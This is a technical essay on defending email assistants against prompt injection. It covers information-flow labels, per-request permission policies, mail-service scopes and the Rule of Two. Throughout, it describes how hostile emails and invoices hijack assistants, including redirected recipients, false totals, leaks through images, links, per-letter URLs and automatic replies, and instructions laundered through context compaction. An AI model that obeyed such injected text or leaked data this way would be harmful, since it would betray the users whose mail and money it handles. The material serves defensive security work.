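
An attacker who only wants to mislead the user doesn't need the assistant to take action. The reader can write that a message is urgent, that a contract contains no penalties or that the user's bank has a new phone number. Every design so far allows this, because the assistant's purpose is to show text to the user. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent misinformation or deception, and an attack success rate of zero in their tests does not cover these attacks.

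The attack is realistic. In Wu and colleagues' tests of forged mailbox faults, the goal that attacks achieved most often was getting the assistant to give a false answer. Those assistants did not separate reading from acting, but doing so would not have corrected the false answers.

Developers can limit the damage from a hostile message by having a separate reader summarise each message and ordinary software put the summaries together. The hostile message can then distort only its own entry. With a single reader for the whole inbox, it could make the assistant leave out a warning from the bank. However, separate readers cannot combine several messages into one account of a project.

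Software should also add the sender's address and a link to the original message to each summary. In EchoLeak, the model was supposed to name its sources, but the attacker's text caused it to leave them out. Ordinary software would have included them regardless. For an important detail, such as a deadline or an amount, the reader can point to a sentence in the message for the software to copy word for word. This prevents invented quotations, but a hostile message can still make the reader choose a misleading sentence or leave out an important one.

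Willison also warned of summaries that trick the user into leaking data. The assistant could display a block of encoded private text with instructions to paste it into a certain website. Using a separate reader for each message helps here too, because each reader has no other private data to encode. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he thinks a model that warns users about such requests could be useful, since a false alarm would do little harm.

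These measures do not help when the message is false and the summary is accurate. Before acting on a summary that mentions money, passwords or a legal commitment, the user should open the original message and confirm the claim with the supposed sender through a different channel.

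## How can the origin of data limit where it goes?

Software can record where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and use that record to decide whether an assistant may act on the data or send it to someone. Security engineers call this information-flow control, and CaMeL's value labels are one example. The software does not have to recognise hostile text, so an attacker gains little by rewording an email. This approach depends on correct labels and can easily block legitimate work.

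### The lattice rules

The idea comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which arranged labels in order of restrictiveness and let information flow only towards labels at least as restrictive. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to assistants. Every value has two labels:

- **An integrity label** records who could have influenced the value. In the simplest version, it is either "trusted" or "untrusted".
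- **A confidentiality label** lists the people who may read the value.

When software combines two values, the result takes the lower integrity of the two, and only people who may read both inputs may read it:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\min(i_1, i_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here $i$ is the integrity, with untrusted below trusted, and $R$ is the set of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. The labels form a lattice because any two of them have a single least restrictive label that is safe for both, and the formula gives that label.

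A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have written a value. Combining two values also combines their lists. For an email, the name on the list can come from a verified sender address.

Software cannot trace which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so it gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything the model has read.

Before a tool call with consequences, the software makes two checks:

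$$\min(i_0, i_1, \dots, i_n) = \text{trusted} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \subseteq R_k \text{ for every value } k \text{ sent}$$

Here, $i_0$ is the integrity of the decision to make the call, the other $i$ terms are the integrity of the values in the call, and $Q$ is the set of recipients. The integrity check keeps strangers from influencing the action, and the confidentiality check keeps private data from reaching people who aren't allowed to read it.

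With only the confidentiality check, a stranger's email could still make the assistant send messages, but only to people already entitled to read them. Private data could go to an outsider if the integrity check were the only one, but no stranger could have influenced the decision to send it, so Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended it.

As with CaMeL, an observer can still infer private facts from whether the assistant takes an action. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would block almost every outgoing action once the assistant had read something private.

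### One invoice, step by step

Suppose someone on a firm's accounts team asks the assistant to send Priya, a teammate, the total from a supplier's invoice. The firm lets the whole team read supplier invoices. As in the two-model design, the planner never sees the invoice, and the reader extracts the total.

| Step | Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | The request | Trusted | Anyone |
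| Software looks up Priya in the staff directory | Her address | Trusted | All staff |
| Software fetches the invoice | The invoice | Untrusted | Accounts team and supplier |
| The reader finds the total | The total | Untrusted | Accounts team and supplier |
| The assistant proposes an email | The decision to send it | Trusted | Anyone |
| | The recipient | Trusted | All staff |
| | The message text | Untrusted | Accounts team and supplier |

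The email passes the confidentiality check because Priya is allowed to read the total, but it fails the integrity check because the total came from outside the firm. If applied strictly, the rules would block what the user asked for.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, therefore lets developers set a separate requirement for each part of a call. The decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, but the message text may be untrusted, so the assistant can now send the email.

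If an attacker has tampered with the invoice, the result depends on the change:

- **A different recipient.** The invoice tells the assistant to send the total to an outside address. An address from the invoice is untrusted, so the software blocks the email.
- **Extra private data.** The invoice tells the assistant to include figures from a salary file that only the user and the personnel department may read. The user is then the only permitted reader of the combined text, so the software blocks the email to Priya.
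- **A false total.** The invoice says £9,400 instead of £4,900. The software allows the email.
- **A harmful link.** The invoice makes the reader return a link to a fake payment page along with the total. The software allows this if the reader may answer in free text, but not if it accepts only a number.

Labels cannot expose the false total because it has the same origin as the real one. A stricter policy would block both.

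The result also depends on how the firm decides who may read an email. Costa and colleagues counted only the sender and recipients as permitted readers in their tests. Under that rule, Priya could not receive the total unless the supplier had also addressed the invoice to her. Office workers often pass on information from emails to people who did not receive them, so a company needs reader lists that reflect how its teams work.

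### How one email can taint a whole session

The assistant could send the total because the planner never read the invoice. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads everything in a single conversation. The conversation's label after $n$ items is

$$L_n = L_0 \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

where $L_0$ is the starting label and each $\ell$ is the label of an item the model has read. This label can become more restrictive but never less. If a morning summary of the inbox includes one newsletter from a stranger, the conversation is untrusted from then on. When the user asks the assistant to move a meeting that afternoon, the software blocks the change because the newsletter might have influenced it.

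The list of permitted readers shrinks too. After the assistant has read a personnel file and a client's contract, the user may be the only person entitled to see anything it writes. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that reading more data, however trustworthy, can never lift such a restriction.

Engineers call this spread "taint", and it is the main practical difficulty with information-flow control. When Costa and colleagues added the rules to an ordinary assistant running on GPT-4o, it completed 37% of AgentDojo's office tasks, down from 75%, and 20% of its workplace chat tasks, down from 93.3%.

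The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each task, but the user then loses the earlier context. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which earlier messages influenced an output, then has the model generate the output again from those messages alone. The new output can safely have a less restrictive label because the model did not receive the other messages.

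### Hiding untrusted values

Like Willison's two-model design, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) can replace text with the name of a variable, but it hides only data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might see the server's arrival times but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

The planner can have the reader answer a question about a hidden value, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The planner can also open a variable, but its contents then taint the conversation.

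FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label, so a developer may allow an action that depends on an untrusted "yes" but not one that depends on an untrusted sentence. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and hides their contents.
2. The reader answers whether they contain a meeting request.
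3. The planner opens this yes-or-no answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the reader puts the meeting's details into a new variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

A stranger cannot make the assistant forward a file, but can still get a false meeting into the calendar because the user asked the assistant to add any requested meeting.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

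| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary assistant with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding values therefore recovered only a small part of the lost utility. FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant with rules was 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, and eight with GPT-4o. The researchers classified 95% of the office tasks as not requiring the planner to read untrusted text, so a model that handled variables well could complete far more than 59% of them.

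With the rules off, the attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary assistant and 21 times against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either system. The security guarantee therefore comes from the checks before each call, while hiding values mainly keeps the assistant useful.

That count of zero successful attacks has several limits. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with rules, which the researchers reclassified after inspecting them. They did not count attacks that only changed text, or actions that their policies allowed, such as certain chat messages. They also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tested version did not enforce answer types, so the experiment did not test how safe it is to act on an untrusted "yes".

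In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES hides untrusted results by default, but treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If a developer added an attachment reader to a mail assistant without labelling it, strangers' text would pass the integrity check and private files would pass the confidentiality check. Unlabelled data should start as untrusted and private, even though this would block more work at first.

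The released version also has only three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. These levels cannot express that Priya's team may read an invoice but the sales team may not.

### Relabelling by the user

A user can deliberately make a value's label less restrictive by declaring the value trustworthy or by letting more people read it. In the invoice example, the user could check the total against the original and confirm it. The software would then mark the total as trusted, and the assistant could use it in a payment.

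The confirmation should cover only the number. If the user relabelled the whole invoice as trusted, any hidden text in it would become trusted too. Relabelling the whole conversation would approve everything the assistant had read that day.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and shows the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The model can either endorse untrusted data or ask a human to approve an action. An endorsement should take effect only when the user confirms it, because a hijacked model could endorse anything.

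### Recovering after a block

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) looks for a permitted way to continue when its rules block an action. It also checks each tool call before it runs, using the label the conversation would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one step, because the conversation may contain nothing confidential until the tool runs. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model receives it.

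If a call fails the first check, the software reports which of these remedies could help:

- The assistant completes a required earlier step, such as a review.
- A person, a fixed rule or another model approves this exact call.
- A trusted program changes the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The assistant does the risky reading in a temporary branch.

A branch is a copy of the conversation with the same label. Before the branch reads anything untrusted, the main conversation fixes the format of the answer, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The software accepts only an answer in this format and discards the rest of the branch. The software cannot undo an email that the branch has already sent.

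An attacker could still send an invoice with a false total in the right format, so the developer has to decide whether to treat the total as trusted in the main conversation.

An approval in APPA applies to one call and changes no labels, so the model needs a new approval if it then changes the recipient. Per-call approval is safer than relabelling when the user wants to allow a single email, but relabelling is more convenient for a value the assistant will use repeatedly.

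Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 longer company workflows. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Utility was 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, depending on the model and the prompt.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp runs when it had all its recovery steps. Completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without branches, while the attack success rate stayed at zero in both cases.

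The comparison with FIDES is less informative. In two configurations of FIDES, 26% to 35% of the Bench-Corp attacks succeeded, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for those configurations and did not include some of the restrictions that Bench-Corp requires, such as limits on the exact recipient. The 1,320 runs also repeated the same 44 task designs with fixed attacks, although in half of them a prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found.

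### A different rule for each request

A system that labels every email body as untrusted will obstruct users who want the assistant to take a value from an email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user's request determine which sources may supply each value. The system can accept values from the request itself, from messages sent by an authenticated sender named in the request, and from protected records in the user's account, such as past payments.

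1. Before anyone uses the assistant, developers list every tool that can change something or send data, the values in its calls that could cause harm, and a default rule for each value.
2. When a request arrives, a language model picks the rules for that task. It reads the request and trusted account details, but no fetched content.
3. As the assistant works, ordinary software records the source of each text.
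4. Before a call that changes something, the software checks that each protected value appears in full in an accepted source.

The assistant can choose its steps as it goes, which a fixed plan would not allow. In one test, the user asked it to download a document from a link in Lily's email and send her a summary. ROPE accepted the link and her address because the user had named her in the request.

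If the user asks to pay a supplier's invoice, ROPE could accept an account number from the supplier's authenticated email. It would then also accept one sent from a hijacked supplier email account, or one the supplier had quoted from someone else, because it trusts the whole message. If the user makes the simpler request to send Priya the total, ROPE would protect the choice of recipient but not restrict the message text, so a false total would get through here too.

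AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require the assistant to change its plan. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without attacks from 46.7% to 36.7%. Among rival defences with low attack success rates, DRIFT completed the most tasks, at 18.3%, while CaMeL completed none. Across four models, ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2% to 0.3%.

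In one failure that closely resembles the invoice problem, a user asked the assistant to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written, so ROPE blocked the payment. Of the 96 tasks without attacks that failed after ROPE blocked a call, 83 involved a value whose only source was untrusted. A list of approved payees would solve many of these cases, as long as strangers could not add to it.

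Across all models and both benchmarks, 51 of the fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 cases, the attacker only changed the assistant's reply to the user. In 21, the assistant sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on untrusted text for a sensitive value.

ROPE's security also depends on the model that picks the rules. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8, which was used in the main tests, with Gemini 3 Flash raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 5.8%. When the rule-picking models were not allowed to loosen the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but the cheaper models completed only 15% to 18.3% of the tasks.

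### Attackers who know the rules

Most of these results come from fixed attack texts, which also made many model-based defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues, who sell security for AI agents, tested an adaptive attack on Progent, the system that limits tools and the values passed to them. A language model writes Progent's policies and can extend them after reading tool results, so the attack presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

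They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and averaged three runs on part of AgentDojo.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the milder wording was also less likely to persuade the assistant. No attack succeeded in the office environment, even without a defence, so the experiment cannot show whether Progent protects mail and calendars. The defence required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues compared FIDES and CaMeL with Progent on paper but did not test them against attacks.

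Progent did worse in a stronger test, in which Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to rewrite each attack repeatedly against the running defence. More than 12% of the attacks succeeded against Progent with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate against DRIFT, which uses a model to judge some actions, rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. The rewriting had almost no effect on ROPE.

ROPE's designers also tried attacks that spread a harmful goal over several steps in the inbox, calendar and files. These succeeded in 28.7% to 71.0% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in none with ROPE.

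Whether ROPE accepts a given value does not depend on how an email is worded, although the wording can change what the assistant attempts. An attacker therefore has to find a harmful action that uses permitted values, put harmful content in free text, or get the software to record the wrong origin. Narisetty and colleagues recommend testing attacks that forge origin data or trick users into approving an action. Such tests would be more informative than testing further variations in wording.

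### Labels in memory and shortened histories

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so many assistants replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. If the software loses the origin labels during this step, the assistant can later treat a stranger's words as the user's.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two programming assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. A system that derives permissions from the latest user message will therefore treat the summary as a request.

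In one example, a user asks about their spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy from the summary, and this policy permits a payment to the attacker's account.

Fei and colleagues isolated the cause by changing only where they put the summary. When they supplied it as a user message, Progent granted new permissions in 21 of 30 cases, and in 16 the new policy named the attacker's account. None of 28 policies changed when they supplied the same kind of summary as a tool result.

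The researchers had modified Progent to write a new policy for each request. Its usual integrations write one policy per session, which avoids this problem but makes the assistant much less useful. The assistant completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a single policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

A better summary does not solve the problem, because advanced models often flagged injected instructions but seldom flagged a false account number written as ordinary data. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and a hostile notice gave a different account. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

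Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for any system that has only the text and no record of who wrote it:

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $p_L$ is the probability that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and $p_A$ is the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. The right-hand side measures how much the text of genuine and forged records differs statistically, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If an attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of real invoices, the system must accept forged invoices as often as real ones.

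Leaving account numbers out of the summary does not always block the attacker's payment either. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the attacker's account number, 78 still allowed the payment, often because they did not restrict the recipient at all.

To fix this, the researchers give the assistant the summary but derive permissions only from the user's original messages. Software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives and copies the messages unchanged during compaction. Before deriving a new policy, it checks that every message is genuine, in order and present. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker could remove a message in which the user cancelled a payment. If any check fails, the assistant gets no permissions for that turn.

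No attack succeeded in 40 test runs with this remedy, and eight adaptive attacks also failed. The remedy cannot protect a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request, because the software records that text as the user's.

These experiments concerned permissions derived from requests, but systems like FIDES also need to keep their labels through compaction. A summary should have the combined label of everything that went into it. This is safe, but a single newsletter would then taint the whole summary. It is better to keep the user's messages word for word, summarise untrusted material separately and hide that summary in a variable. Microsoft is considering letting labels become less restrictive after compaction. This would be safe only if the untrusted text had not influenced the new summary, and a paraphrase can easily preserve an attacker's account number.

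Saved memory has the same weakness over a longer period. Some assistants keep a file of standing instructions that they can edit, and load it as a user message in the next session. If an injection adds a sentence to this file, the assistant can read it weeks later as an instruction from the user. The software should therefore store an origin label with every saved entry and restore the label when the assistant reads the entry.

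The user's contact list can also turn untrusted data into trusted data. If the assistant saves a supplier's address from a forged email, and a later task treats the contact list as reliable, the address will pass a check it would have failed when it arrived. ROPE prevents this by requiring that any value written to a trusted record either come from the platform itself or pass a check at least as strict as any that will later rely on it. An assistant that cannot enforce such a rule should keep the addresses it collects in a separate, untrusted list until the user confirms them.

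## Which permissions should the assistant hold?

An assistant without the right to send mail cannot email the user's files to a stranger, even if the stranger's message tells it to. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement or on correct labels. It follows the principle of least privilege, which is to grant a program only the rights its current task needs. The principle is hard to apply to assistants because mail services offer fairly coarse rights and an assistant's task changes with every request.

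### What Gmail and Outlook let users grant

When a user connects an assistant to a mailbox, the mail service lists the rights the assistant requests and asks the user to approve them. Google calls a bundle of rights a scope, and Microsoft calls it a permission. Other software reaches Outlook mail through an interface called Microsoft Graph. The table compares Google's and Microsoft's official lists.

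| What the assistant may do | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| See headers but not bodies | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read whole messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts but not send them | None | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also allows deletion |
| Only send mail | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Write drafts and send mail | `gmail.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` |
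| Read, write and send mail | `gmail.modify` | `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` |
| Also delete mail permanently, bypassing the trash | `mail.google.com` (full access) | No separate permission |
| Change mailbox settings | `gmail.settings.basic` | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |

Metadata-only access protects the bodies of messages, so an attacker cannot use the assistant to steal the text of a contract. But text written by strangers still reaches the assistant. Google's metadata scope includes the headers, and Microsoft's leaves out only the body, preview, attachments and some extra properties, so both deliver the subject line. Nassi and colleagues made Gemini start a video call using only a subject line. If a job such as counting a client's messages doesn't need subject lines, the connector should remove them before the model receives the list.

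Gmail has no scope for writing drafts without sending them. Google describes `gmail.compose` as the right to "Manage drafts and send emails", and the broader scopes also include sending. A developer who wants an assistant that only drafts has to request a scope that allows sending, then give the model no tool for it. This works only if the model has no other way to reach the mailbox, so if the assistant can run code, the developer must also keep the Gmail credential out of that code's reach.

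Microsoft has separate permissions for editing mail and sending it. The Outlook connector from the software company Unique holds `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`. According to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the connector only creates drafts, and the user sends them from Outlook. A hijacked assistant could still delete mail or change the recipient of a draft the user had already written.

Permission to change mailbox settings is more dangerous than it sounds. An attacker could get the assistant to create a filter that hides the bank's warnings, and the filter would keep working after the conversation ends. Microsoft notes that `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` does not include permission to send mail, but it does let the assistant change automatic replies. An attacker could get the assistant to put private text into the user's out-of-office message, then email the user and receive the text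 in the automatic reply.

Older mail protocols don't allow such fine distinctions. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3 under the full-access scope. EmailStateGuard, which checks claims about a mailbox with the mail provider, can use IMAP. On Gmail, it would then need permission to delete everything in a mailbox just to check whether it was full. Such a program should give the assistant only the answer, not the credential.

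Google also ranks scopes by sensitivity, but the ranking can mislead developers of assistants. It classes permission to send mail as "sensitive" and permission to view metadata as "restricted", the stricter class. The ranking reflects how much user data an application can obtain, which makes sense for a shop's program that only sends receipts. For an assistant that already reads strangers' mail, however, adding permission to send is more dangerous than adding permission to view metadata.

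Even well-chosen scopes are too broad for most requests, because the user grants them once for every task the assistant may ever perform. If $N(T)$ is the set of rights that task $T$ needs, the grant $G$ must satisfy

$$G \supseteq \bigcup_T N(T)$$

and during any one task the assistant also holds the unneeded rights $G \setminus N(T)$. It does not need to send anything to summarise the inbox, for example, but if it sometimes sends replies, it has that right during the summary as well.

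### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes leaks like EchoLeak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to reach something worth stealing, and the data has to get out.

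Users can create this combination by accident when they connect several tools that are harmless on their own. A single tool can also have all three properties. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. He points out that vendors can fix leaks in their own products but cannot protect users who combine tools themselves.

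Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. It includes actions that send no data to anyone, such as deleting an appointment or opening a window, which a rule against data theft would not cover. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

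An email assistant needs all three properties for its ordinary work. It reads new messages from anyone, searches old ones for context and sends replies. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot and suggests a way to remove each one.

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | What the user loses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Process mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers | An attack from a trusted sender's hijacked account |
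| B | Give it no sensitive data, as in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox | Unwanted messages, but no theft of private data |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers | A false summary, or harmful text sent to a trusted recipient |

Removing B defeats the purpose of the assistant, and removing A amounts to a strict sender allowlist, so most users would have to restrict C. But Meta's suggestion for C covers only sending. An assistant that can send only to trusted recipients could still delete mail or cancel meetings. Satisfying the rule as written would also require removing those tools from the session or having a person approve their use.

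Developers can divide much office work between sessions. One session could read the inbox and write summaries and drafts, but have no tools to send anything or make other changes. Another could carry out instructions the user types, such as moving Thursday's meeting, without reading any mail. The user would decide what to pass from one to the other.

The acting session must not receive a stranger's text from the reading session. If it loads a note that the reading session saved, it has all three properties again. For the same reason, it should receive only the numbers and times of calendar events, not their titles or descriptions.

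An assistant's permissions can also change during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first uses the internet, then gains access to internal systems after the software has permanently disabled its outside communication. Software could likewise remove a mail assistant's permission to send before the assistant opens a stranger's message. It must not restore that permission later in the session, because the message is still in the model's input.

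Meta reports no experiment, so the support for the rule is an argument about what an attack requires. That argument is sound if the developer has identified every outward channel, but it does not cover lesser harms such as false information in an answer. Meta also warns that a user may approve an action without thinking, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Who may receive mail

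A recipient limit lets the assistant send mail only to certain addresses. The narrowest useful limit allows only the user's own address, which is enough for a daily summary. A broader one adds people the user names in the request. A company might set an even broader limit that allows its own domain or everyone in the user's contacts.

Each extension of the assistant's permissions gives an attacker new options. Limiting recipients to the company's domain keeps a salary file from outsiders, but not from colleagues who have no right to see it. Limiting recipients to known contacts still lets a hijacked assistant send phishing mail to the people most likely to trust it, as in Wu and colleagues' tests.

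Replies are the hardest case because a stranger who sends a message is the proper recipient of the reply. If the software lets the assistant write only to people already in the conversation, an attacker who started the conversation is still allowed as a recipient and can ask for private data in the first message. The developer therefore has to either limit the private material available to the model that writes the reply or leave the sending to the user.

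The software has to check every field that can deliver something to a person, including CC, BCC, event guests and file-sharing lists. Mailing lists need special care because they may have outside members.

The software also has to record where each address came from, as it does with saved contacts. Under the "No-History-Promotion" rule in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an address from an untrusted request does not become acceptable just because it appears again later.

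### Ways out other than email

Willison warns that attackers can use any tool that makes web requests to send out stolen data, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link. Attacks on calendars and file stores have also extracted data without a web request from the assistant.

| Channel | How data can leave | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Images in answers | The browser loads an address that contains the data | Do not load outside images |
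| Links in answers | The user clicks on an address that contains the data | Remove links that the model composed |
| Web tools | The assistant opens an address that contains the data | Open only addresses from trusted sources |
| Calendar events | Guests or people who share the calendar read the event | Create private events without guests |
| File sharing | The assistant adds a reader or creates a public link | Withhold the right to share |
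| Saved files | A background service opens a link in the file | Remove links that the model composed |
| Code | A program contacts the attacker's server | Block all network access and test the block |
| Automatic replies | Anyone who writes to the user receives the text | Withhold the right to change settings |

For a travel assistant, another of its hypothetical agents, Meta would allow web requests only to addresses returned by trusted sources, and not to any the agent constructed. Both conditions are needed. If the agent were only barred from constructing addresses, an attacker's email could supply 26 ready-made links, one for each letter, and have the assistant spell out a password by opening them in order. The attacker could then read the password from the requests reaching their server.

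A permission can let an application share data even if its name doesn't mention sharing. Microsoft's `Notes.ReadWrite.All` appears to cover only reading and writing OneNote notebooks, but according to its description, it also lets an application share them. Developers should check the description of every permission for sharing, inviting and publishing.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns against relying on human approval for just one outgoing channel. In its example, an agent may read customer records and draft messages, but a person must approve each message before it is sent. That approval "does not undo the sensitive read" or stop the agent from disclosing the records through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send out.

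### Rights for a single request

Limits on recipients and channels still apply to every task in the same way. Progent instead creates a separate policy on tool calls for each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate it with a user who asks an assistant to do what a certain to-do email says:

1. **Write the first policy.** A language model reads the request and the list of tools, but no mail. Its policy allows only a search for emails from that sender with that subject.
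2. **Ask for more rights.** The to-do email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. These rules add rights, so they need approval.
3. **Narrow the rights.** The assistant looks up the user's Slack name. The model then proposes to allow messages only to that name, and the software accepts this automatically.
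4. **Block the attack.** One of the recent emails tells the assistant to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model is fooled and proposes to allow this, the software detects a new right and again requires approval. Without approval, it blocks the email, and the assistant can continue with the summary.

The software blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call takes precedence over one that allows it. To detect new rights, it compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the software accepts the change automatically only when

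$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If it would, the new policy needs approval, even if it also removes other rights. The assistant's rights therefore can't grow without approval, even if an email misleads the model that writes the policy.

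Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Shi, He and colleagues report that Progent maintained utility on both benchmarks.

In the main tests, the software approved every request for more rights to simulate a careless user, so the low rates do not depend on anyone refusing a harmful request. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, though a single wrong approval can be enough for an attack to succeed.

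The researchers also added a fixed rule that allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. Fixed rules override each request's policy, so the tests measured limits on actions more than limits on reading. An office assistant with the same rule could open private mail unrelated to the request.

Progent did less well against other attacks, and 26.67% of Wu and colleagues' forged mailbox faults still succeeded. It is not designed to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, or attacks on the text of an answer. It could therefore allow a payment the user requested to go to a false account number.

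### Policies written without reading the mail

Conseca, a design by Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian (*Contextual Agent Security*, 2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, though the assistant itself can read everything. The policy-writing model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some context that the developer has chosen to trust. The policy then stays the same for the whole task, and ordinary software enforces it.

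In one example, Alice asks her assistant to reply to urgent work emails. The policy allows the assistant to send mail from her account to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting emails. Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check. For example, the policy forbids deletion because the task does not involve deleting any emails.

The researchers tested a prototype on 20 tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The table shows averages over five runs.

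| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0 of 20 |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the fixed policy that forbade only deletion. Both blocked some unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple assistant often failed to find another way to finish the task. A more capable model might fail fewer tasks.

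For the security test, the researchers added an email with instructions for the assistant to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the assistant did so even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca behaved as intended, but one email is a very small test, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

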